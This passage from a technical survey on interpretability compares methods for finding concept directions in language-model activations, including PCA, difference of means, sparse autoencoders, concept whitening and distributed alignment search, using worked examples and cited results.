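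For example, suppose the differences have mean 2 and variance 0.5 in the concept coordinate, mean 0 and variance 1 in the length coordinate, and no correlation between the two. Centred PCA returns the length direction because length has the larger variance. Uncentred PCA adds the squared mean to each variance, which gives 0.5 + 2² = 4.5 for the concept and 1 for length, so it returns the concept direction.

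The names of these variants can be misleading. In EasySteer, "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair, which leaves +dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2. These already average to zero, so PCA's own centring doesn't change them and the method keeps the concept. "Diff PCA" applies PCA to the differences, and a standard PCA routine centres them, which removes Δ.

PCA can still find the concept from centred differences, for the same reason that it can from positive examples alone. If some pairs differ strongly in the concept and others only slightly, the differences still vary along it. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) apply PCA to the centred differences between correct and incorrect programs, and explain that this isolates correctness if it causes most of the variation. If length or formatting causes more, correctness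 falls on a component that the method discards.

### PCA against the difference of means

In August 2026, Henry compared uncentred PCA on matched pairs, the favourable case for PCA, with the difference of means. The test covered 17 concepts in six language models, with 250 sentence pairs per concept, and both methods used the same training pairs and the same layer. On held-out sentences, the difference of means had an AUROC 0.0071 higher than PCA's at one choice of layer (95% interval 0.0033 to 0.0111) and 0.0045 higher at another. It was ahead in all six models, but the difference was small enough to meet the criterion for practical equivalence that Henry had fixed in advance.

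The algebra explains the near-tie. In most combinations Δ dominated the differences, and the median cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.99. The gap was concentrated in the minority of combinations where the directions diverged. Henry gives an average gap of 0.003 for the 111 comparisons with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, 0.025 for the 67 between 0.90 and 0.99, and 0.139 for the 26 below 0.90. These figures don't quite fit the main result, because they imply an overall average of 0.028, nearly five times what the two layers' results imply. The gap grows as similarity falls, as expected, but its exact sizes are doubtful.

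The gap stayed about the same from 10 training pairs to 200, which suggests that the two methods estimate different directions, and that PCA is not just a noisier estimate of the same one. A low cosine similarity between the two directions is therefore a warning sign, easy to compute, that something other than the concept varies a lot from pair to pair.

Im and Li found a much larger difference when they used the directions for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs to change its answers. They steered Llama-7B-Chat toward seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and accepting correction, and measured how often it chose the matching option out of two. Averaged over the seven behaviours, it did so 75% of the time with the difference of means and 53% of the time with PCA, whether they applied PCA to paired differences or to all the activations. For accepting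 correction, they plotted the activations and found that the two classes differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one PCA had returned.

Centring would explain part of this, since Im and Li describe PCA as finding the direction of highest variance among the differences. The format of the pairs may explain the rest. Each pair was the same question with different answer letters at the end. If the desired answer is (A) for half the questions and (B) for the other half, each difference d is Δ plus or minus a vector ℓ for the change of letter. ℓ cancels in the mean but adds ℓℓᵀ to the average of ddᵀ, so PCA returns the direction of ℓ if ℓ is longer than Δ, with or without centring. PCA on all the activations would return this direction too, which would explain why the two versions scored nearly the same.

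Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on a reading task, in which a direction had to pick the correct program out of four candidates. They used four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and varied the prompt, the token position and the source of the training data. The difference of means did better overall on both benchmarks, but the choice of method explained 14% of the variation in accuracy on one and only 3% on the other. In one configuration on the first benchmark, PCA picked the correct program 61–66% of the time, depending on the model, and the difference of means 69–72%, compared with 25% for guessing.

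PCA sometimes steers a model better than the difference of means does. Xu and colleagues steered two models toward truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without steering, 57% with the difference of means and 63% with PCA. But on the same questions PCA scored about a point lower than the difference of means in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and it scored slightly lower in both models on open-ended questions. Doing better in one of four comparisons is not much reason to prefer PCA, especially when matched pairs are available. The difference of means also needs no decision about centring or sign.

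### How much of the variance concepts account for

How often PCA on all activations finds a concept depends on where concept directions rank by variance. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) report that concept directions lie mostly among low-variance directions, and warn that analyses based on PCA can miss them. However, they use the variance of the unembedding matrix, not of the activations. This matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final activation with that token's vector.

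Researchers took concept directions from the activations of 17 language models, using differences of means for 27 word-level concepts such as verb tense. They then measured how much of each direction's squared length fell along the high-variance directions of the unembedding vectors. In all 17 models, this share was lower than it would be if squared length were spread in proportion to variance. But random directions also fall below that baseline, because their squared length is spread evenly over all directions while the variance is concentrated in a few. Compared with random directions, the concept directions leaned further toward low variance in 13 of the 17 models, and the average effect was less than a third as large as in the first comparison.

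This is decent evidence about the unembedding matrix, but PCA on activations ranks directions by the covariance of the activations, which Acharya and colleagues did not test. Measurements on activations suggest the opposite. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared about 1,000 directions at each layer over the tokens of 32 stories, and activations varied more along its 64 concept vectors than along random directions.

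However, a concept direction needs much more variance to rank first than to beat a random direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish true statements from false ones at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It then compared the share of variance along the probe's direction with the share along the highest-variance direction perpendicular to it.

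| Statements | Truth direction | Largest perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|
| "The city of Paris is in France" | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| The same kind, with "not" | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two such facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| How many of five cities are in a country | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| A sum such as 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% | 32.6% |

An average direction in this model's 4,096-dimensional space accounts for 0.024% of the variance. The truth direction for sums therefore has about 40 times the average variance, but another direction has 32 times as much variance as that. Although the probe separated true sums from false ones well, the first principal component would almost certainly have been a different direction. For negated and joined facts, the truth direction has more variance than any direction perpendicular to it, so PCA has a good chance of finding it.

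The probe's weights are a filter, in the sense of the last section, and the matching pattern may have more variance, so the table may understate truth's share of the variance. But the datasets themselves raise that share, because half the statements in each are false and all of them follow one template, which leaves little else to vary. Building such a dataset requires knowing which statements are true, so even when PCA succeeds here without labels, much of the supervision has gone into choosing the examples.

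## How do unsupervised methods learn a basis of many directions?

Principal component analysis produces a full basis without labels, but it makes the directions perpendicular and ranks them by variance, and concept directions need not be perpendicular or have high variance. Other unsupervised methods make different assumptions about how concepts combine. The network's own coordinates are also a basis, and they require no fitting.

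### The network's own coordinates

In the early 2010s, researchers often interpreted a single unit (one coordinate of a layer) by looking at the images that gave it the highest values. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did the same for random directions in AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, and in a network trained on handwritten digits. The top images for a random direction resembled one another about as much as those for a unit. For one random direction, they were digits with a round upper stroke. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

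However, they judged the resemblance by eye and looked only at the highest-scoring images. If a network places similar images close together, the images furthest out along almost any direction will look alike. The experiment is therefore a better reason to distrust top images than to conclude that units are no different from random directions. Elhage and colleagues argue that the non-linear step applied to such units makes concepts more likely to line up with the axes, though often they don't.

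In *The Signs Were Always There* (June 2026), Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang argued that individual dimensions of language models are readable after all. They ran each token in the vocabulary through the model on its own and recorded only the sign of each dimension in its activation. A dimension that is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other words would score (1 + 0.9 − 0.3)/2 = 0.8 for "animal". They kept the dimensions that scored at least 0.75, then rated each token by the share of those dimensions that had the sign typical of the concept.

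With up to 50 example words for each of 175 concepts, this gave an AUROC of at least 0.998 in four language models. On words not used in the construction, the AUROC in Gemma 3-4B was 0.990, and in running text it ranged from 0.82 to 0.96, depending on the model.

This is impressive for a method without training, but the method used 41 dimensions for the typical concept in the held-out test, rather than a single coordinate. Counting matching signs amounts to taking a weighted sum of the signs, with weights of +1, −1 or 0. Signs along random axes would also preserve much of the information. Two vectors at an angle θ have the same sign along a random direction with probability 1 − θ/180°, so activations 45° apart agree on three quarters of their signs on average, and perpendicular ones agree on half.

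Nalagatla and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, shuffling the signs across dimensions reduced the model's next-token accuracy to zero. In the second, they applied the method to networks with random weights, and it found none of the 175 concepts in two models and 11 of them in a third. These controls show that the signs carry learned information, but they don't show that the original axes are special, because neither control rotates the axes.

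de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, did test rotations, in 12 language models. For each unit of one model, they found the most correlated axis of another model on some sentences and measured the correlation on others. The average was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but had the same sign in every pair of models. It was also positive on average when they matched axes to linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is.

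A rotation fitted to the targets did far better than the original axes, so a better basis exists. One shared rotation worked about as well as a separate one for each linguistic task. But the tasks involved only 23 quantities, which is few for spaces with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Finding the rotation also required labels.

### What each method assumes

Most methods for learning a basis approximate each activation a as Wz, where the columns of W are directions and z lists how strongly each is present. Many choices of W fit equally well, because for any invertible matrix R, the directions WR⁻¹ with strengths Rz give the same result. Each method therefore needs a further assumption to choose among them.

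PCA's assumptions can produce directions that mix concepts. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) applied singular value decomposition, which is PCA without the centring, to an image classifier. Both vehicle parts and dog paws scored high along the direction most relevant to the class "police van". Graziani and colleagues then clustered the high-scoring images and averaged the activations in each cluster, which gave one vector for the graphics on police vans and another for dog fur.

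Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the strengths of different concepts vary independently. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, which leaves only a rotation to choose. Sums of independent quantities tend to be closer to Gaussian (bell-shaped) than the quantities themselves, so ICA picks the rotation whose scores are least Gaussian. It fails if the strengths are themselves Gaussian, because every rotation then looks the same. This is probably not the main problem here, since most concepts are absent from most inputs, which makes their strengths far from Gaussian. The independence assumption is harder to defend, because concepts often occur together. For example, texts that mention goalkeepers usually mention football. Standard ICA also finds at most d directions, where d is the number of activation dimensions.

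*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early studies found ICA no more interpretable than sparse autoencoders. It also cites a 2026 study by Liu and Han, who found that ICA did about as well as sparse autoencoders and attributed the earlier results to implementations that didn't suit activations. The number of directions also matters. ICA ranked last in a comparison in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025), but it had only 768 directions, while the sparse autoencoders they trained had 6,144.

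Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in the directions or their strengths, so concepts can only add, and "hot" and "cold" need two directions instead of opposite ends of one. Activations usually contain negative numbers, so researchers mostly use a variant, semi-NMF, that restricts only the strengths. The original method has a unique solution if, among other conditions, each concept appears nearly alone in at least one example, but few sentences contain so little besides a single concept.

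Factor analysis assumes that a few shared factors explain why coordinates vary together, and that the rest is separate noise in each coordinate. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, write the model as

a = Wz + ε, with covariance WWᵀ + Ψ,

where the factors z are independent with variance 1, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances. Suppose one factor adds equally to three coordinates, W = (1, 1, 1), and the noise variances are 1, 1 and 10. PCA counts the noise as variance like any other, so its first component is (0.12, 0.12, 0.99), almost exactly the noisy third coordinate. Factor analysis relies on the covariances between coordinates, which are all 1, and recovers (1, 1, 1).

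With several factors, however, factor analysis identifies only the subspace they span. Rotating the factors by any orthogonal matrix Q leaves the covariance unchanged, because (WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ, so the fit gives no reason to treat any single column of the loading matrix W as a concept direction. The noise model also privileges the network's own coordinates, which is questionable in the residual stream.

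Shafran and colleagues use a *mixture* of factor analysers, so the important directions can differ between regions of the space. Each region k has its own centre μₖ and subspace, and an activation in it is a = μₖ + Wₖz + ε. They fitted up to 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National" whose local directions separated the token's different uses. Others covered a theme such as films. A broad concept like emotion spanned several neighbouring regions, so here too a concept need not match a single region.

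Cornet and colleagues assume instead that concepts are recurring differences between activations. They compute the differences between random pairs of activations, cluster them, and use the centre of each cluster as a direction. This is similar to the difference of means, but uses clusters instead of labelled groups.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder assumes that there are many concepts, possibly more than dimensions, but that only a few are present in any one input. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two dimensions, along directions 120° apart:

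d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Each input contains exactly one of the three concepts, at strength 1, and the concepts are equally common. An orthogonal basis has only two axes, too few for each concept to have its own. The variance is 0.5 in every direction, so PCA doesn't determine a unique pair of axes.

A dictionary of three directions can hold all the concepts, but its size doesn't determine which directions it contains. The opposite directions −d₁, −d₂ and −d₃ also reconstruct every input with non-negative strengths, because d₁ = (−d₂) + (−d₃). However, they need two active directions for each input, while the true ones need only one. Preferring fewer active directions therefore selects the right dictionary.

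In the autoencoder, an encoder computes the strengths, z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), where σ turns weak responses into zeros. A decoder then rebuilds the activation, â = W_dec z + b_dec. Each latent j has an encoder vector, row j of W_enc, and a decoder vector, column j of W_dec. Classical dictionary learning solves a new optimisation problem to find z for every activation, whereas a trained encoder computes z in one step, which makes autoencoders practical for language models.

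In the example, the encoder and decoder vectors can both be d₁, d₂ and d₃, with zero biases and σ = ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The activation (1, 0) has dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 with the three encoder vectors, so z = (1, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is exact. If the first two concepts occur together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so z = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the reconstruction is only half as long as the activation. The scheme works well if concepts rarely occur together.

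The standard version minimises the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ × the sum of the strengths zⱼ.

The second term is the L1 penalty. In the example, it equals λ per input with the true directions and 2λ with their opposites. Designers usually fix every decoder vector at length 1. Otherwise training could halve the strengths and double the decoder vectors, which would halve the penalty without making the strengths any sparser.

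The L1 penalty also makes the estimated strengths too small. If one latent matches an input of strength 1, the loss for an estimated strength z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9. Penalising the *number* of active latents would avoid this, but that number doesn't change when the weights change slightly, so the penalty provides no gradient for ordinary gradient descent.

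Two popular variants deal with this differently. TopK keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, passes any output above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents using an approximate gradient. The table shows three encoder outputs before and after each function, for two inputs.

| Function | Strong input (0.9, 0.7, 0.1) | Weak input (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
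|---|---|---|
| ReLU, used with L1 | (0.9, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) |
| TopK with k = 1 | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.3, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 | (0.9, 0.7, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, so it can drop a strong concept from an input with many concepts and keep a weak one in an input with few. A later variant, Batch TopK, sets the total for a batch of inputs, so the number can vary between them. JumpReLU has no fixed number but needs more tuning. According to Barez and colleagues, it gives the best reported reconstructions for a given sparsity, though such gains don't reliably improve results on other tasks.

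None of these variants guarantees that the dictionary it learns is the one the network uses. Classical results on recovering the true directions assume that those directions are close enough to perpendicular, which is probably not the case for correlated concepts in a language model. Up to half the latents in a poorly tuned autoencoder may never activate, and training with a different random seed can produce a substantially different dictionary.

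### Encoder or decoder vector?

Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and either could be taken as the concept's direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, choose the decoder vector because, in Haufe and colleagues' terms, the encoder vector is a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, and the decoder vector is a pattern, which describes how that signal appears in the data.

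The encoder and decoder vectors coincide in the three-concept example because only one concept is present at a time. Suppose instead that two concepts often occur together and have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). To measure the first without interference from the second, the encoder vector must have a dot product of 1 with (1, 0) and 0 with (0.8, 0.6). The only such vector is (1, −1.33), which is 53° from the first concept's direction. Adding it to an activation to strengthen the first concept would also weaken the second. Adding the decoder vector, (1, 0), would strengthen only the first, provided that the dictionary is right.

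### Naming a latent

Training gives each latent an index but no description of what it represents. To find one, researchers usually collect passages on which the latent is strongly active, ask a language model what they have in common, and score its explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to score it. In simulation, a model predicts the latent's strengths from the explanation, and researchers correlate the predictions with the true values. In detection, a model uses the explanation to pick out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks correctly show where the latent is active. Detection and fuzzing need less compute than simulation, and their results can be summarised as an AUROC.

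Strongly activating passages can mislead in the same way as the top images of 2013. They show what the latent responds to most, but not how often the concept occurs without activating the latent. Jørgensen and Hansen instead name latents from labelled data, using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and their user-chosen tags. For each latent and tag, they predict the tag when the latent is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They score these predictions with F1, adjusted for how common the tag is. F1 is high only if most of the predicted posts have the tag and most posts with the tag are predicted. A latent for one baseball team would fail the second condition for the tag "baseball". This procedure can only assign names that are already in the data, which gives up some of the advantage of an unsupervised method.

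Shafran and colleagues found that, on average, 75% of the sparse autoencoder latents active on an activation could not be interpreted directly from the surrounding text. Although the figure comes from a comparison with their own method, it is a reminder that published examples are often the clearest ones.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often splits one latent into several. Splitting a latent for "bank" into one for investment banks and one for river banks is an improvement. But the latent may also split into several that each respond to the word in some narrow context, so that none represents the whole concept. The concept then no longer has a single latent, and its number of directions depends partly on the size of the dictionary. Splitting can still be seen as a choice of detail, since a user who finds all the fragments can combine them.

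Absorption is a more serious problem, because a latent can look correct and still miss cases. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words that start with S, which is inactive on "short" because a separate latent for that word has absorbed part of its direction.

The sparsity penalty encourages solutions in which a general latent stays inactive on some inputs that contain its feature. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + t, where s and t are perpendicular unit vectors for the initial S and the rest of the word. Two separate latents reconstruct it with strengths of 1 and 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A single latent with the direction (s + t)/√2 reconstructs it with strength 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. The loss is lower when the general latent for initial S is inactive, even though "short" starts with S, so better optimisation won't remove the problem.

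Researchers can detect absorption because the activation still contains the information. They train a linear probe for words that start with S and look for tokens where the probe responds strongly, the general latent is inactive, and another active latent points partly along the probe's direction. The probe needs labels, but if they are available, it may detect these words better than the general latent anyway. Researchers can also change the autoencoder. Matryoshka autoencoders learn nested dictionaries, in which a small inner dictionary must reconstruct the activation by itself. A specific latent outside the inner dictionary then can't replace a general latent inside it on "short", although absorption can still happen within the inner dictionary.

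### Networks with random weights

Heap and colleagues asked whether good explanations show that a network has learned the concepts they describe. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explained 100 randomly chosen latents and judged the explanations by fuzzing.

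In many settings, the AUROC was similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models. The AUROC was near chance in a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random starting vector, so the random networks' scores depended on each token having a consistent vector.

A likely explanation is that text is already sparse. Any particular word is absent from most positions, and a random network can preserve enough information about the word for an autoencoder to recover it. Heap and colleagues illustrated this by compressing three sparse features into two dimensions and passing them through a small random network. The recovered features were still sparse. Heap and colleagues did not settle whether this is what happens in the larger networks.

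The explanations for latents in random networks may be accurate because those latents respond to particular words. A latent that responds only to "serendipitous", for example, is easy to explain correctly. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if those latents represented more abstract concepts. In the random models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The score measures how well an explanation fits a latent, so a separate test is needed to show that the latent represents more than a word.

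Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues could tell the two apart by their explanation scores, but they used one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in small models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is a different case, since a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare in the way a particular word is.

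The control by Nalagatla and colleagues suggests a better test for language. Their sign method required different animal words, for example, to share a pattern, and it found almost nothing in random networks. A random network can preserve the difference between "horse" and "table", but it hasn't learned to place "horse" near "sparrow". A latent named "animals" should therefore respond to animal words that weren't used to choose its name, and do so better than the best latent from a random copy of the network.

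## How is one coordinate trained to carry one named concept?

Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's latent only after training. If they have labelled examples of a concept, they can instead reserve a coordinate for it beforehand and train until that coordinate carries the concept. Some methods retrain the network to do this, while others leave the network unchanged and search for a direction that already behaves as the concept should.

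### Concept whitening

The most direct approach is a concept bottleneck model. Doumanoglou and colleagues describe it as a layer that predicts labelled concepts from an image, one per coordinate, followed by a linear layer that predicts the class from those concepts. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) wanted named coordinates without restricting the classifier to a list of concepts.

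Their method replaces one batch normalisation layer, a common component that centres each coordinate and scales it to a variance of 1. Concept whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. If μ is the mean activation and T the total covariance, the whitened activation is

z = W(a − μ), with WᵀW = T⁻¹.

As in independent component analysis, this leaves only a rotation to choose, but here labelled examples determine it. Given example images for each of k concepts, the method looks for perpendicular unit vectors q₁, …, qₖ that maximise

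the sum over j of (the mean of qⱼ·z over the examples of concept j).

The layer then outputs qⱼ·z as its j-th coordinate. The remaining coordinates have no assigned concept.

Training alternates between improving classification and aligning the rotation with the concept examples. The network's weights change for 20 batches while the rotation stays fixed, and then the rotation changes for one step while the weights stay fixed. Chen and colleagues started from trained networks and needed only one more pass through the data. The concept examples can come from a different dataset than the one used for classification. Their networks classified scenes, such as bedrooms and airfields, and the concepts were objects cropped from other photographs.

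With a single concept and a frozen network, this is linear discriminant analysis again. The best q points along W(μ₊ − μ), so the score q·z is proportional to (μ₊ − μ)ᵀT⁻¹(a − μ). In the earlier example with sentence length, T⁻¹(μ₊ − μ) is proportional to (6, −1), which gives the same filter. Concept whitening differs because the network adapts during training and several concepts share one set of perpendicular axes.

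Accuracy on the scenes changed little across the four image classifiers, by between −0.6 and +0.2 percentage points. But whitening forces the scores on any two axes to be uncorrelated, so two axes can't both follow their concepts exactly if the concepts often appear together, as airplanes and sky do. If two concepts have a correlation of 0.8, the best compromise that treats both equally gives each axis a correlation of 0.89 with its own concept and 0.45 with the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving each group of related concepts a subspace in which coordinates may correlate.

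Separation between concepts was measured by the cosine similarity between activations for images of different concepts. It averaged about 0.74 in a standard ResNet18 and 0.05 with concept whitening. Adding a loss that trained the standard network to classify the concepts left the average at about 0.74. The rotation that aligns concepts with axes doesn't change any dot product, so the improvement must come from the whitening and the retraining.

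They also used AUROC to test how well each axis separated its own concept from 79 others, and called this measure purity. The axes generally scored higher than directions from linear classifiers in the original networks. But this measure doesn't test whether an axis also carries other information, which is what Naowarat and colleagues mean by purity. An airplane axis could rank airplanes first and still sort all other images by the amount of sky. Something similar happened in an early layer, where the top images on the airplane axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background, because two layers can't compute much more than that.

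### Distributed alignment search

Concept whitening changes the network, so it can't show where the original network represented a concept. Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the weights frozen. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built DAS on the interchange intervention in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). This intervention runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base's activation with the same part of the source's before the network finishes running on the base. If that part carries the concept, the output should be what the network would give for the base if it had the source's value of the concept.

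For a single direction v, the swap is

a′ = a_base + (a_source·v − a_base·v)v.

The new activation has the source's score on v and matches the base in every direction perpendicular to v. For a larger subspace of k dimensions, one rotates both activations with R, replaces the base's first k coordinates with the source's, and rotates the result back.

To train R, researchers need a hypothesis about how the concept affects the output, in the form of a small algorithm with the concept as an intermediate variable. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm gives a target y*, the answer after the same swap of the concept's value. DAS then minimises

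the sum over pairs of −log P(y* | base input, with a′ in place of a_base).

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's answer matches the target. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. In practice, researchers can test only some of them.

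Geiger and colleagues illustrate the swap with a network that computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input by 20°,

a = p(0.94, 0.34) + q(−0.34, 0.94),

and it answers "yes" if a₁ + a₂ − 1.8 is positive. Take the base (p, q) = (0, 1), with activation (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1), with activation (0.60, 1.28). Swapping p should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

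Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which is still "no". Along the direction v = (0.94, 0.34), the base has a component of 0 and the source has a component of 1, so swapping that component gives a′ = (−0.34, 0.94) + (0.94, 0.34) = (0.60, 1.28). The output is then 0.08, which is "yes".

This pair alone doesn't determine v, because a direction at 30° also gives "yes". A pair with the same p, such as base (1, 1) and source (1, 0), excludes that direction. The swap should change nothing here, but swapping along the 30° direction lowers the output from 0.08 to −0.16, which changes the answer to "no". The training set therefore needs pairs that agree on the concept and differ in other ways.

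A range of directions can give high or even perfect accuracy on the full set of 16 possible pairs. The first neuron is 20° away from the right direction and gives the correct answer for 15 pairs, while a direction 15° away gives it for all 16.

The swap also uses the same vector to read the concept and to write it. This makes the swap exact here because p and q have perpendicular directions. Otherwise, an exact swap needs two different vectors, like a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. A general invertible matrix can provide them, but a rotation can't. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with any learnable invertible map in place of the rotation. Researchers must also choose how many coordinates to swap, though a variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number through a mask with values between 0 and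 1.

In their first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). DAS found subspaces for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with 100% accuracy, while a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on training pairs, so they are probably somewhat too high.

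The second experiment shows that a subspace can pass the test without holding the intended concept. A version of BERT had to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for whether the first word entails the second, again with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word's identity. Replacing both words also replaces the relation between them, so the output was right even though the subspace stored only the words. Trying to split the equality subspace the same way reached only 51% accuracy, which suggests that this subspace does hold the relation.

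### Training on the model's own text

It is hard to write an algorithm that predicts the next word for a concept like "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tests two methods that use text as the target instead. Both train a vector w on responses that contain the concept, using the language model's ordinary loss and keeping the model's weights frozen.

The simpler one is the supervised steering vector. It adds w to the activation aᵢ of every token i and minimises

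−Σₜ log P(yₜ | prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; with aᵢ + w in place of each aᵢ),

where yₜ is the t-th token of the response. This loss never compares activations with and without the concept. It rewards any vector that makes later layers produce the right text, even if activations normally don't vary along it.

Rank-1 representation finetuning, or ReFT-r1, makes one unit vector both detect the concept and produce it. Each training step does the following:

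1. Compute a score for every token, sᵢ = max(0, aᵢ·w).
2. Average the k highest scores to get a strength m.
3. Add m·w to every token's activation.
4. Change w to lower the text loss plus λ times the sum of the scores outside the top k.

Suppose four tokens score 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, and k = 2. Then m = 2, so the method adds 2w to each activation, and the penalty is 0.5λ. If w doesn't respond to the text, m is zero and the activations don't change, so w has to detect something present in them. The penalty discourages w from responding to most tokens. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ReFT-r1 steered models far better than the supervised steering vector.

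In any labelled dataset, examples with and without a concept can differ in other ways too, and that is a risk here. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training responses with the concept, and the model under study wrote the ones without it. A vector can therefore lower the loss partly by making the model sound like GPT-4o-mini. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses with the concept for all 500 concepts, a component shared by all the learned vectors would be a sign of this.

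### Can a learned map find structure that isn't there?

Both DAS and the text-trained vectors rely on a search for something that changes the output in a chosen way. The main objection is that a flexible enough search can succeed through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can happen with a single direction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Their toy network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2a₂ + a₃, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal. They call the first neuron disconnected because it varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second dormant because it would affect the output but is always zero.

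The next swap is along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5. The activations (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5) differ by 4/√2 in their scores on v, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if v carried x. The difference in scores comes from the disconnected neuron, but the swap also changes the dormant neuron, which affects the output.

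Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a drink to", which should end in "Anna". The model uses the order of the first two names to determine which one to repeat. They trained DAS directions for this order in the residual stream and in the neurons of an MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). Earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Its 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations don't affect the layer's output.

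The table gives the average drop in the model's preference for the right name after a swap between sentences with opposite name orders. A drop above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What the swap replaces | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

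In the MLP layer, swapping one direction had a large effect, although swapping the whole activation did not have the intended effect. Most of the one-direction effect vanished when the disconnected part of the direction was removed. In the residual stream, the three swaps had similar effects. No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part that three attention heads known to use the name order can't read. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the illusion, since every later layer works from it, which leaves less room for a hidden bypass.

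The word "illusion" is debatable. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the toy network, rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction the faithful one and turns the other two into a disconnected and dormant pair. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are different components of the model, so it seems reasonable to keep the distinction between illusory and faithful directions for real networks.

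A more general form of the objection applies to nonlinear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, DAS can align any algorithm perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof also assumes a few conditions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that for each possible answer there is an activation that produces it. The map can then act as a lookup table. The swapped coordinates identify both inputs, and the map sends them to an activation that gives the required answer.

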